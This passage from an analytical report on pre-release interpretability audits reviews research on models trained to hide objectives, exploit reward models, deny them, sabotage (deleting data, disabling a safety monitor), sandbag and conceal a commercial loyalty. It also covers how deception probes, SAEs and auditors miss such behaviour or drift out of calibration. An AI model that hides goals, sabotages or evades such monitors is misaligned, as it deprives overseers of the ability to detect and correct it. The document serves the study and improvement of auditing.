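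thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes METR as questioning the methods in Anthropic's risk report while affirming that the risk was low. A reviewer can stop at reporting both judgments, but an adjudicator with a veto would have to decide whether a conclusion that is probably right passes when the argument for it is weak. Leaving the verdict to an expert therefore postpones deciding what counts as good enough, and the answer may then depend on who the expert is.

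Cotra (2026) makes a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. The science of losing control of AI is too young to have settled methods to audit against, and Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgment. If an adjudicator sees secret evidence and announces only "pass", other researchers can't learn from the decision. Writing about regulators, Martino Lena raises the related worry that outside experts still grade against standards the companies set. When OpenAI measured the dangerous capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, for example, it counted refusals as successes. That choice is defensible, because overstating a capability may be safer than missing it, but it is a decision about which error to prefer. An adjudicator who adopts the developer's definitions also adopts many such decisions.

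Common standards are at an early stage. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions it worked under. AEF-1 covers how evaluators work but does not specify what result should stop a model. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists Appia among several forums through which the company hopes to develop open practices for governments, companies and independent assessors. In November, OpenAI still held that no standards existed for embedded evaluations.

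In the meantime, an adjudicator could judge the developer's own claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims. This fits well with safety cases, though a developer could choose claims that are easy to defend. The adjudicator should therefore be able to reject a claim as too weak for the decision. It should also publish its reasons, redacted where needed, so that later decisions can build on earlier ones, much as courts build on precedent. That answers part of Cotra's objection, but only if enough of the evidence can be public for others to follow the adjudicator's reasoning.

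### Internal audit as a partial substitute

A company that won't give outsiders full access could give it to an internal audit department. Such departments are standard in banks and listed companies, and their main feature is that the auditors report directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how one might work at an AI developer. It sees advantages in a mixed model, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists when needed. The executive can see the most sensitive material, and the specialists add skill and credibility.

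Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that in-house auditors raise more concerns about independence than outside ones. The company's board also has an interest in the launch, so having the auditors report to it protects them from the product team but doesn't remove the company's stake. Gomez and colleagues also find that audits of models need scarce specialists and go out of date fastest, whereas audits of governance rely on established methods. Internal auditors would probably be better at verifying that the team tested the right snapshot, or that nobody overrode a failed check, than at deciding what a probe score means. An outside adjudicator would benefit from having them do the first two tasks.

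### One invented audit under four commitments

In a hypothetical case, a company fits a deception probe to its finished model and runs it on 2,000 test scenarios. The limit is 40 flagged scenarios (2.0%), and the probe flags 48 (2.4%). The auditors have carried out every planned step. Investigators read the 48 transcripts and judge 41 harmless, mostly because the model was writing fiction or explaining somebody else's lie. They can't explain the other 7.

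| The company committed to | What it must do now | Where discretion enters |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical threshold | Block the release | Earlier, in the choice of probe, scenarios and limit |
| A procedure | Publish the 2.4% and the investigators' findings; it may then release | Afterwards, when the company decides what to do about them |
| A qualitative criterion, such as a "strong argument" | Show that its argument is still strong despite the 7 unexplained cases | When the company's leaders judge their own argument |
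| An independent adjudicator with a veto | Hand over the evidence and accept the verdict | In the choice of adjudicator, the access it gets and its judgment |

Under the numerical threshold, the company will be tempted to subtract the 41 harmless flags, which would lower the rate to 0.35% and let it pass easily. If the 2.0% limit already allowed for some harmless flags, this would be a mistake because it would make the same allowance twice. The company could also argue that the model exceeded the limit by chance. If the scenarios are a random sample, a model whose true rate is exactly 2.0% will produce 48 or more flags about 12% of the time. Both arguments might be reasonable, but the company needed to write them into the rule before it saw the score.

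The 7 unexplained cases are more worrying than the 2.4%, and the numerical rule doesn't account for them. If the probe had flagged only those 7 scenarios, the model would have passed with the same possible problem. Under the procedural commitment, readers would at least learn about them. The qualitative criterion would require the company to address them, but its leaders could decide that 7 cases in 2,000 don't matter much. An adjudicator could ask for steering experiments on those scenarios and block the release until it had the results, though a different adjudicator might allow the release.

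The company could also have combined two of the commitments by letting the 2.4% result block the release automatically and giving only the adjudicator the power to lift the block, with published reasons. The 41 harmless flags would then delay the release but not necessarily prevent it. The company couldn't dismiss the other 7 flags itself, but the adjudicator would need enough access to the model to find out what they were.

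## How often interpretability audits catch problems and raise false alarms

The decision about what a probe reading of 2.4% means depends on the audit's error rates, whether a rule or an adjudicator makes it. Researchers estimate these rates with planted faults. In some experiments, people or AI agents investigate a whole model with several tools and name the fault they think they have found. In others, researchers run a single detector, usually a probe, on many separate answers. Most of the measured false-alarm rates apply to single answers, not whole models.

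### One hidden objective and four teams

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a blind test in which one team planted a fault in a model and four other teams looked for it. The first team taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models (AI systems that score answers during training) make 52 particular errors, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. It then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests it had learned a general objective of getting high scores and not just 47 separate habits. The team also trained it never to admit this.

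Three of the four auditing teams found the objective. Their key step was finding the small set of training documents that described the errors. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, did not find the objective.

Interpretability helped, though it's hard to say how much. A researcher on the best-performing team found the documents in 90 minutes by prompting the model with a sentence about concerning AI behaviour and browsing the SAE features that became active. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data, using the same sentence, worked equally well. The SAE had a clearer advantage when the search started from an omelette recipe with chocolate in it. A search for similar text returned only more recipes, but some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were about reward-model errors. Switching those features on and off showed that they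 caused the model to add chocolate.

All four teams examined the same model and knew that something was wrong with it, and the team that failed had been given less to work with, so three successes out of four don't establish a detection rate of 75%. The game also included no clean model, so no team could have raised a false alarm.

### The same game with AI auditors

Human auditors can't repeat the game because they already know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. In July 2025, Anthropic therefore tested an investigator agent on the same model. With chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools, the agent found the objective in 13% of runs. It often fixated on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%, which confirms that an audit's detection rate depends heavily on the effort put into it. Both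 figures may overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic had also used the game to develop it.

A second agent held hundreds of conversations with each test model and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. A third agent built behavioural tests for a fault that a researcher had named. Its test distinguished models with the fault from models without it in 88% of runs. Unlike the earlier evaluations, this one included clean models, but the task is easier than an audit because the agent is told what to look for.

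### AuditBench

Tests with a single planted objective give little evidence about how well audits catch other faults. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours for *AuditBench*, including flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. All the models in the main experiment are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

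Each behaviour comes in four versions. Half of the models learned it from example conversations, and the other half from invented documents that describe it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained the models not to confess, either by fine-tuning them on conversations with the confessions removed or by KTO, a method that also penalises the original confessions. KTO worked better. Sheshadri and colleagues report that it reduced confessions by document-trained models from about 51% of test prompts to about 2%.

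An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 audits. The agent ended each audit with ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and another model judged whether any of them matched it.

| What the investigator had besides chat | Success rate across all models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
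| Transcripts from Petri, an automated behavioural auditor | 30.9% |
| Automated prefilling (forcing the first words of an answer) | 51.6% |
| Automated sampling of the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Automated text completion (continuing raw text, with no chat format) | 58.0% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. In each, a helper model writes many varied prompts and returns all the results to the investigator. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than chat alone. Most of the gain came from document-trained models, on which automated text completion reached 86.6% after the weaker training against confession. A model that has learned a behaviour from documents may reproduce them when asked to continue a text, which could explain the gain.

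The five white-box tools were two kinds of steering, an SAE, and two methods that translate activations into words. Their effect depended on how the model had been trained:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Success with chat alone, then the average with a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Invented documents | Fine-tuning | 40.2%, then 46.9% |
| Example conversations | Fine-tuning | 33.5%, then 34.4% |
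| Invented documents | KTO | 3.5 percentage points lower with the tool |
| Example conversations | KTO | 3.8 percentage points lower with the tool |

Nobody knows which row is most like a frontier model with an accidental fault. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning may leave unusually readable traces inside a model, which would make all four groups easier to audit than a model with an accidental fault. But the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and a stronger one might make much better use of the same tools.

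### Good evidence that the investigator wastes

The investigator sometimes missed the fault even when a tool produced the right clue, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. For example, one model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers directly into its code. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and coding but never tested for that kind of cheating.

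Investigator agents also neglected useful tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. Other tools were misleading. Models steered towards honesty often reported misalignment they didn't have, and the agent then spent its time on false leads. This is probably why honesty steering did worse than no extra tool.

Other results were clear successes. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. In the version trained on documents and then fine-tuned against confession, the investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. It found it in 14 of 16 with a tool that describes activations in words, and in 15 of 16 with automated prefilling, which doesn't use internals.

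A developer that checks only whether a tool's output contains the clue will therefore overestimate how well its audit works. It needs to measure the error rates of the whole procedure, including the investigator who reads the output and the judge who scores the result.

### Why 58% is not a detection rate

A pass/fail audit has to establish whether a model is faulty. The AuditBench investigator doesn't do this, because it is told that there is a planted behaviour and always finishes with ten guesses. A company that blocked every model for which the investigator produced a guess would block all 56 faulty models and every clean one. If the company acted only on the most confident guess, the success rate would probably fall below 58%, but the published results don't show how far.

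The investigator gets ten guesses and there are only 14 behaviours, so somebody who had memorised the list could name ten at random and succeed 71% of the time without examining the model. The investigator did not have the list, so this doesn't undermine the published results. But the benchmark is now public, and a future agent that had seen it in training could score well by guessing from the list.

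AuditBench cannot provide a false-alarm rate either, because every target model has a fault. Researchers could add controls fairly easily by training several models in the same way on harmless documents or conversations, mixing them with the faulty ones, and requiring a verdict on each. The original Llama model would be a less suitable control because it has quirks of its own, which an investigator might reasonably report.

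### A blind audit that included sound models

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), the Anthropic experiment mentioned earlier, did include controls. Its methods were mostly behavioural, so its error rates don't apply to interpretability audits, but its results are directly relevant to how to turn an audit into a pass/fail rule.

The researchers trained three saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal work. The saboteurs did things such as deleting data or disabling a safety monitor, and they were not trained to evade audits. The researchers also included two benign models. Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor then had two hours to classify the five models. The auditor classified all five correctly, giving each saboteur a probability above 97% of trying to sabotage the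 company and each benign model a probability below 50%.

Without the human, Petri's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The scores for individual transcripts nearly always flagged sabotage by the other two, but this evidence disappeared in averages over thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The benign models also misbehaved more than the production version of Sonnet 4.5.

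Anthropic could not have separated the saboteurs from the benign models with any limit on the average misalignment score. A limit just above the benign models' scores would have caught only one of the three saboteurs, while a limit just above production Sonnet 4.5's score would have caught all three but also blocked both benign models. The auditor succeeded by reading the worst transcripts, so a better rule might require a person to investigate every transcript above a certain score and block the model if any shows deliberate sabotage.

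### Deception probes set to a 1% false-alarm rate

Probes suit numerical rules better because researchers can choose the false-alarm rate. They run the probe on answers they assume are honest and set the cut-off at the score that only 1% of those answers exceed.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that simple probes caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-alarm rate. They had trained the probes on pairs of prompts, one telling the model to be honest and the other to deceive.

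Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute and could reproduce the 96% detection rate only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The probe scores each answer by averaging the scores of its tokens, so the cut-off should come from the distribution of those averages. The code instead used the scores of individual tokens, pooled across all answers. With the correct method, the detection rate on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. The original cut-off must have been too low, so the true false-alarm rate was above 1%. An error like this would be serious in a release rule, because nothing about the probe itself would look wrong.

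A detection rate of 73% on single answers can still mean a low detection rate for whole models. The earlier rule blocks a model if a probe flags more than 2% of 2,000 conversations, so it allows up to 40 flags. If the corrected rates hold, the probe would flag about 20 conversations from a model that never lied and about 34 from a model that lied in 1% of them. A model would have to lie in about 1.4% of the conversations before the expected number of flags reached 40. A model that lied rarely would therefore usually pass, even if it lied about something important.

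Papers often report a different statistic, AUROC, which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't measure performance at a particular cut-off, so a detector can have a very high AUROC and still be a poor basis for a pass/fail rule.

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks such as returning a purchase or clearing an inbox, put them under pressure, and compared what the agents reported with what they had done. A probe for explicit false claims, tested on runs by Google's Gemini, reached an AUROC of 0.979.

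| False-alarm rate per turn | Share of the 37 deceptive runs detected | Chance of a false alarm somewhere in a clean 16-turn run |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 15% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 28% |
| 5% | 100% | 56% |

The last column is calculated for a run of 16 turns, the benchmark's average, assuming that errors on different turns are independent. Errors probably cluster within runs, so the real figures may be lower, but an acceptable rate per turn can still become an unacceptable rate per task. The test also puts the probe at a disadvantage. Outsiders can't read Gemini's activations, so Zhang and colleagues replayed its transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, a smaller open model, and probed that instead. A developer probing its own model might do better.

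### Different kinds of lie

A probe trained on one kind of lie often fails on another. The main evidence comes from Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of lies and honest answers from open models, in which the lies vary in both reason and subject. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes on one part of it, in which the prompt tells the model to deceive. With full access and the most data, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on that kind of lie and 0.67 on kinds they had not seen. They did no better than guessing on multiple-choice questions where a model gave a wrong answer to avoid helping with something harmful. More training data usually improved detection of the kind of lie used in training but slightly worsened detection of other kinds, perhaps because the probes were learning to recognise the instruction to lie.

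Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, show how misleading a detection rate can be by itself. These are their results for a simple probe two-thirds of the way through Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, an open model:

| Kind of lie | AUROC | Share of lies detected |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about the model | 0.84 | 99% |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 10% |
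| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.31 | 76% |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.13 | 0% |

Moustafa and colleagues used a standard cut-off and did not fix the false-alarm rate. In the third row, the probe detected 76% of lies, but it probably flagged most honest answers too, because an AUROC of 0.31 means that honest answers usually score higher than lies. In the last row, the scores are even more strongly reversed. Flipping them would give an AUROC of 0.87, but an auditor would have to know in advance that this kind of lie needs a reversed probe.

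The information does seem to be present in the activations. Moustafa and colleagues trained a separate probe on each kind of lie, using activations from a follow-up question, and got AUROCs between 0.82 and 1.00. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes and also favours matching them to particular kinds of deception. On one set of factual lies, using a matched probe raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. A company could therefore use a set of specialised probes, but their false alarms would add up. Ten independent probes, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, would together flag nearly 10% of honest answers.

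Lies that a model tells without being instructed to may be the hardest to detect, and they matter most for an audit. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a detector with an overall AUROC of 0.98 on Llama 3.3 70B, but that figure came mostly from deception that followed an instruction, where detection was close to perfect. For spontaneous deception, the AUROC was 0.72 in one version of the experiment and 0.53 in the other.

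### Whether the test models are really lying

Poor results can also come from flawed tests. A model trained to make a false statement may have learned to produce it without representing it as false, in which case there is no lie to detect. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of open model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. They also had an AI reviewer check the multiple-choice questions behind one part of Liars' Bench. It judged that about 20% had the wrong answer marked as correct and another 10% had several correct answers, an ambiguous one or none. Spot checks by hand found a similar error rate. These errors may explain some of the bad scores on harmful multiple-choice questions.

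To get firmer ground truth, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms that state a hidden belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. One believes the user is female. It uses feminine endings when asked to translate a sentence into French, but denies knowing the user's gender if the user asks.

Detectors that had worked well on instructed lies did much worse on these models. Scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of honest answers that pass, so guessing gives 0.5. The median score for the type of probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used fell from 0.85 to 0.52. A new probe, which reads the activations when the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A judge that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the comparison favors the judge because the researchers had kept only cases where the reasoning revealed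 the belief.

The first probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still ranked many lies above honest answers, so part of the problem was the cut-off. Cooney and colleagues had set it using ordinary chat answers, and it was poorly suited to questions about hidden behaviour. A company that fixes a cut-off using everyday conversations and then applies it to an audit would risk the same mistake.

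### The same denial, honest in one model and false in another

Probes improved considerably within a few months. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, collected 163,016 transcripts and trained larger probes that read many layers and tokens at once. They tested the probes on seven of the models from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own. As a well-chosen control, they asked each model about goals it did not have as well as its hidden goal, so the probes had to distinguish the model's false denials from its honest ones.

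On five of the eight models, the AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997. It was 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that hid a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately underperformed in mathematics. This is far better than earlier probes had managed, though the test set was somewhat favourable, since it included only lies that were recognisable from the model's written reasoning. (The probe itself didn't see the reasoning.)

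A much simpler method did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908. The researchers asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible replies. So the experiment shows that false denials can be detected, but not that detecting them requires looking at the activations.

The eighth model shows that a probe can work well with one prompt and fail with another. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and deny doing so, but to behave normally with users of the free version. When the prompt identified a business customer, the probe detected 94% of the false denials at a 2% false-alarm rate. When the prompt identified a free user, the probe detected 2% at the same false-alarm rate, which is no better than flagging answers at random.

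The probe may not have made a mistake in the second case, because the model perhaps doesn't represent the goal as its own with free users, and its denial then would not be a lie in the relevant sense. But an auditor who tested only the free version would clear a model with a hidden commercial loyalty. Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that using probes for ambitious audits before release requires a better understanding of such personas. Including an example of the hidden behaviour in the conversation could be a partial remedy. For the underperforming model, this raised the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.93, but an auditor would first have to find such an example.

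### Sparse autoencoders as detectors

The record of SAEs is weaker. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features could help detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. The SAEs did worse than simple probes on the original activations, which also needed little compute, and the team made basic SAE research a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match SAEs on several related tasks, such as identifying misleading correlations and poor-quality data.

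Part of the explanation may be that SAEs miss most of the features they should find. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data built from known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. Real activations may be easier or harder, and nobody has a list of their true features to check against. Moustafa and colleagues had a milder result, but the added complexity of SAEs still brought little improvement, since lie detectors built on SAE features performed about as well as those built on ordinary activations.

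In all these tests, the SAE had to detect something researchers could already describe, and a probe is the natural tool for that. In the 2025 auditing game and on the models biased against AI regulation, SAEs were useful for suggesting a fault the auditor had not thought of. But auditors can't measure a feature's false-alarm rate in advance if they don't yet know which feature will matter. SAEs therefore seem better suited to starting an investigation than to deciding whether a model passes.

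### How much a perfect score would prove

Catching every planted fault proves less than one might expect when there are few of them. If an audit has a true detection rate *d*, the chance that it catches all *n* independent model organisms is *dⁿ*. The lower limit of a 95% confidence bound is the value of *d* at which this chance is just 5%:

*d* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Model organisms, all caught | Detection rate is at least (95% confidence) |
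|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 14 | 81% |
| 59 | 95% |

The audit by Treutlein and colleagues caught all three saboteurs, but with so few models, that result is compatible with a detection rate as low as 37%. Passing both benign models is likewise compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. AuditBench has 56 models, but the four versions of each behaviour have a lot in common, so if an audit caught them all, a sample size of 14 would be more cautious than 56. A company that wanted to claim a 95% detection rate would need to test its audit on 59 independent faults without a miss, or 93 with one miss.

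The formula also assumes that the planted faults are representative of real ones. The results on spontaneous deception give a reason to doubt this, and adding more model organisms of the same kind wouldn't make the faults more representative. A company could reduce the problem by having several separate teams plant faults in different ways and reporting the detection rate for each.

### What a pass or a fail would then mean

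Suppose again that one model in ten has a serious hidden fault. The table shows how an audit result should change that estimate. The last two rows use the results from the model with the hidden commercial loyalty as if they applied to whole models, although they apply to single answers.

| Audit | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of a fault after a pass | Chance of a fault after a fail |
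|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 50% | 10% | 5.8% | 36% |
| More sensitive | 90% | 10% | 1.2% | 50% |
| Fewer false alarms | 50% | 1% | 5.3% | 85% |
| Probe, business customers | 94% | 2% | 0.7% | 84% |
| Probe, free users | 2% | 2% | 10% | 10% |

Raising the detection rate from 50% to 90% makes a pass much more reassuring, but a model that fails still has at most a 50% chance of having a problem. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% makes a fail much stronger evidence of a problem, with little effect on how reassuring a pass is.

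The last two rows are for the same probe on the same model, and an auditor wouldn't know beforehand which one applied. If the tests had a 50% chance of bringing out the hidden loyalty, the effective detection rate would be 48%. A fail would then raise the chance of a fault from 10% to 73%, while a pass would lower it only to 5.6%. On those figures, a company could reasonably stop and investigate after a fail, but a pass would give it little reassurance.

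## Whether a threshold set during training still fits the finished model

An audit's error rates apply only to one model at one stage of its training. A developer that tests for dangerous capabilities can give every model the same questions, so a score of 60% means much the same in June as it did in March. Probes and SAEs fit only one model's activations, so a company that sets a threshold in March may be basing it on tools that researchers will have to refit by June.

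### What drift does to a fixed cut-off

Suppose a probe's scores for honest answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and a spread (standard deviation) of 1. Its scores for deceptive answers have mean 3 and the same spread, and the company sets the cut-off at 2.33. If Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*, the error rates are

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(2.33 − 0) ≈ 1%

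detection rate = 1 − Φ(2.33 − 3) ≈ 75%

Training then continues, the scores move, and the company keeps its cut-off:

| What moved | Honest mean | Deceptive mean | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 3 | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Honest scores rose | 1 | 3 | 9% | 75% | 0.92 |
| Deceptive scores fell | 0 | 2 | 1% | 37% | 0.92 |
| Both rose | 1 | 4 | 9% | 95% | 0.98 |
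| Both fell | −1 | 2 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 |

The rule in the earlier example blocks a model if the probe flags more than 40 of 2,000 conversations. With a false-alarm rate of 9%, an honest model would produce about 180 flags and fail. With a detection rate of 37% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the expected number of flags would reach 40 only if the model lied in about 2.8% of the conversations, compared with 1.4% before the drift.

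In the last two rows the AUROC hasn't changed, because all the scores moved together and the probe still ranks lies above honest answers as well as before. A developer that checked only the AUROC would conclude that nothing was wrong.

### Validating the features or validating the pipeline

The 2024 safety-case sketch on Anthropic's blog anticipated this problem for SAE features and offered two ways to address it. Both use three model organisms that the developers consider representative of the most plausible kinds of malign AI.

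Developers can validate either the features or the pipeline. To validate the features, they learn them from the base model, which has only learned to predict text, and show that the features keep their meaning through post-training, the later stages that turn the base model into an assistant. They then test the same features on model organisms derived from the base model. To validate the pipeline, they learn, label and select features from scratch for each model organism, without using any information about how that organism was trained.

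The requirements are otherwise nearly the same. Some features of concern must activate whenever the model organism misbehaves and stay inactive in harmless situations, and switching them off must prevent the misbehaviour.

The choice affects what a company can promise. If features survive post-training, the company can specify them in March, and perhaps a limit on their activity too. If they don't, it can specify only the procedure for finding them. The sketch calls the first option more convenient but optimistic. It also warns that representations may change while a model works through a long context, in which case even features learned from the finished model could miss some of its reasoning.

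### Probes that still rank well

Probes often still work after the model changes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trains probes for harmful requests on four base models and applies them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. The direction separating safe from unsafe requests had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. A probe responds only to movement along its own direction, so some of the rotation may not have affected it.

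Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, got less reassuring results from 2,520 tests on two chat models. Storing the weights at lower precision reduced a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of tests, but light fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%, depending on the method. Probes for private information were the most fragile, and probes for refusal were the least. Retraining the probes on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still in the model but the old probes no longer detected it well.

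Probes are harder to transfer between independently trained models because the models' activations have no common coordinates. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) expressed activations relative to a set of shared anchors. Probes built this way remained predictive on other models but occasionally failed even when the property was still readable in the new model.

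A probe can also rank well while its predicted scores are badly wrong. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used probes to predict how checkpoints of OLMo3-7B, an open model, would score on benchmarks. A probe from an early checkpoint had an AUROC of 0.76 on that checkpoint and 0.73 to 0.76 on three later ones. When the researchers damaged the last checkpoint with random noise, its real score fell from 0.50 to 0.29, but the probe predicted 0.46 and its AUROC stayed above 0.75. The damaged model would have passed a threshold that required a predicted score of at least 0.4.

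### Thresholds that stop working

The most direct evidence on fixed thresholds comes from *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026). Shire and Kim trained probes to detect harmful requests, set each cut-off to give 1% false alarms, and applied the probes and cut-offs unchanged to an updated model. Across 18 comparisons, the AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, but the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in another.

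The false alarm rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when Mistral-7B went from base model to chat model. The opposite problem occurred between two versions of the chat model, where the share of harmful requests detected fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. These two cases closely resemble the last two rows of the drift table.

Real drift is more complicated than the table shows, because the spread of the scores changes as well as the mean. Among the cases in the first half of the study where the false-alarm rate moved substantially, an estimate that used both changes came within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in that rate 86% of the time, compared with 27% for an estimate that used only the shift in the mean. In the worked example, raising the spread of honest scores from 1 to 1.5 would raise the false-alarm rate to 6% even if the mean stayed the same.

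Setting the threshold later in training may help. In the first half of Shire and Kim's study, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in 8 of 9 comparisons that started from a base model. In the second half, which covered mostly updates to chat models, the rate changed by a factor of two in either direction in only 3 of 9 comparisons. The last four post-training steps of two open model families changed the rate by less than a quarter. Shire and Kim caution that the two halves also format prompts differently, so the stage of training may not explain the difference. Their models are also small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and frontier developers may train much more heavily in those last steps.

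Safety training seems to move thresholds more than other training does. On one model, fine-tuning on either of two safety datasets pushed the false-alarm rate more than five times as far from its target, on a logarithmic scale, as fine-tuning on general instructions did. There was only one training run for each dataset and length of training. If the result is replicated, it is a problem for pass/fail rules, because a company whose model fails an audit will probably respond with more safety training, and the old threshold would be least reliable for the second audit.

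All of these probes detect harmful requests. Deception probes may become outdated sooner. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied how post-training changes the way models judge a text. In the two models with checkpoints from each stage, the change occurred during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues. From the middle layers onwards, the activations at positions after the text carried this change, rather than those of the text itself. Deception probes usually read the model's answer or its reply to a follow-up question, where those changes would show up.

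### The same dictionary with different active features

An SAE trained on a base model also works fairly well on the chat model. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) found that such SAEs reconstructed the chat models' activations only 7% to 8% worse than the base models'. *DLM-Scope* (2026) found almost no loss in another type of language model, except at the deepest layer.

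The features that matter can differ between a base model and its chat version. Galichin and colleagues picked the 64 features most associated with harmful requests in a small Gemma base model and the 64 most associated with them in its chat version. Only 5 were on both lists. Using the chat model's list, the researchers could remove most of the chat model's tendency to refuse, lowering its safety score from 1.0 to about 0.1. With the base model's list, the score fell only to about 0.7.

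*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a milder difference. An SAE trained further on chat data reconstructed the direction associated with refusal with a cosine similarity of 0.98 (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.86 for the original SAE. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers reused an SAE on a much larger model. They trained it with 2.1 million features on the GPT-4o base model and applied it to post-trained versions.

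So a company could reasonably fix the SAE early but should choose the list of worrying features late. That rules out the simplest version of the sketch's first option, in which developers name the features during training and only count their activations afterwards.

Validating the pipeline avoids this problem, but a recipe that works on one model may fail on the next. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) applied the same probe recipe to models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. On unfamiliar writing styles, the AUROC was 0.65, 0.76, 0.61 and 0.49 respectively, so the recipe looked promising at 4 billion parameters but did no better than guessing at 27 billion. Training the probes on more varied styles raised the AUROC to 0.98 at both of these sizes, though the improved probes may have learned to recognise the instruction to deceive instead of the deception. A developer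 would need to repeat the validation on model organisms built from the new model, or at least from one of similar size.

### Fixing a recipe for the number

The main remedy is to commit to a method for calculating the cut-off. In March, the company promises to run the finished probe on a specified set of clean controls in June and to set the cut-off at the 99th percentile of their scores. Nobody knows the number in March, but the company can't adjust it to suit the model's results.

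Makers of security software use similar methods. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes how to recalibrate each new version of a detector on harmless samples, so that a calibrated score of 0.3 always corresponds to 1% false alarms. On credit card data held back from the calibration, the actual rate was 1.02%. The approach also worked on the language models that Shire and Kim tested. Using 1,000 stored harmless prompts, they brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine comparisons from the first half of their study.

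The number of clean controls depends on how precise the rate must be. For a target rate *p* and a tolerated relative error *r*, Berlin gives the approximation

*n* ≈ 4 / (*r*²*p*)

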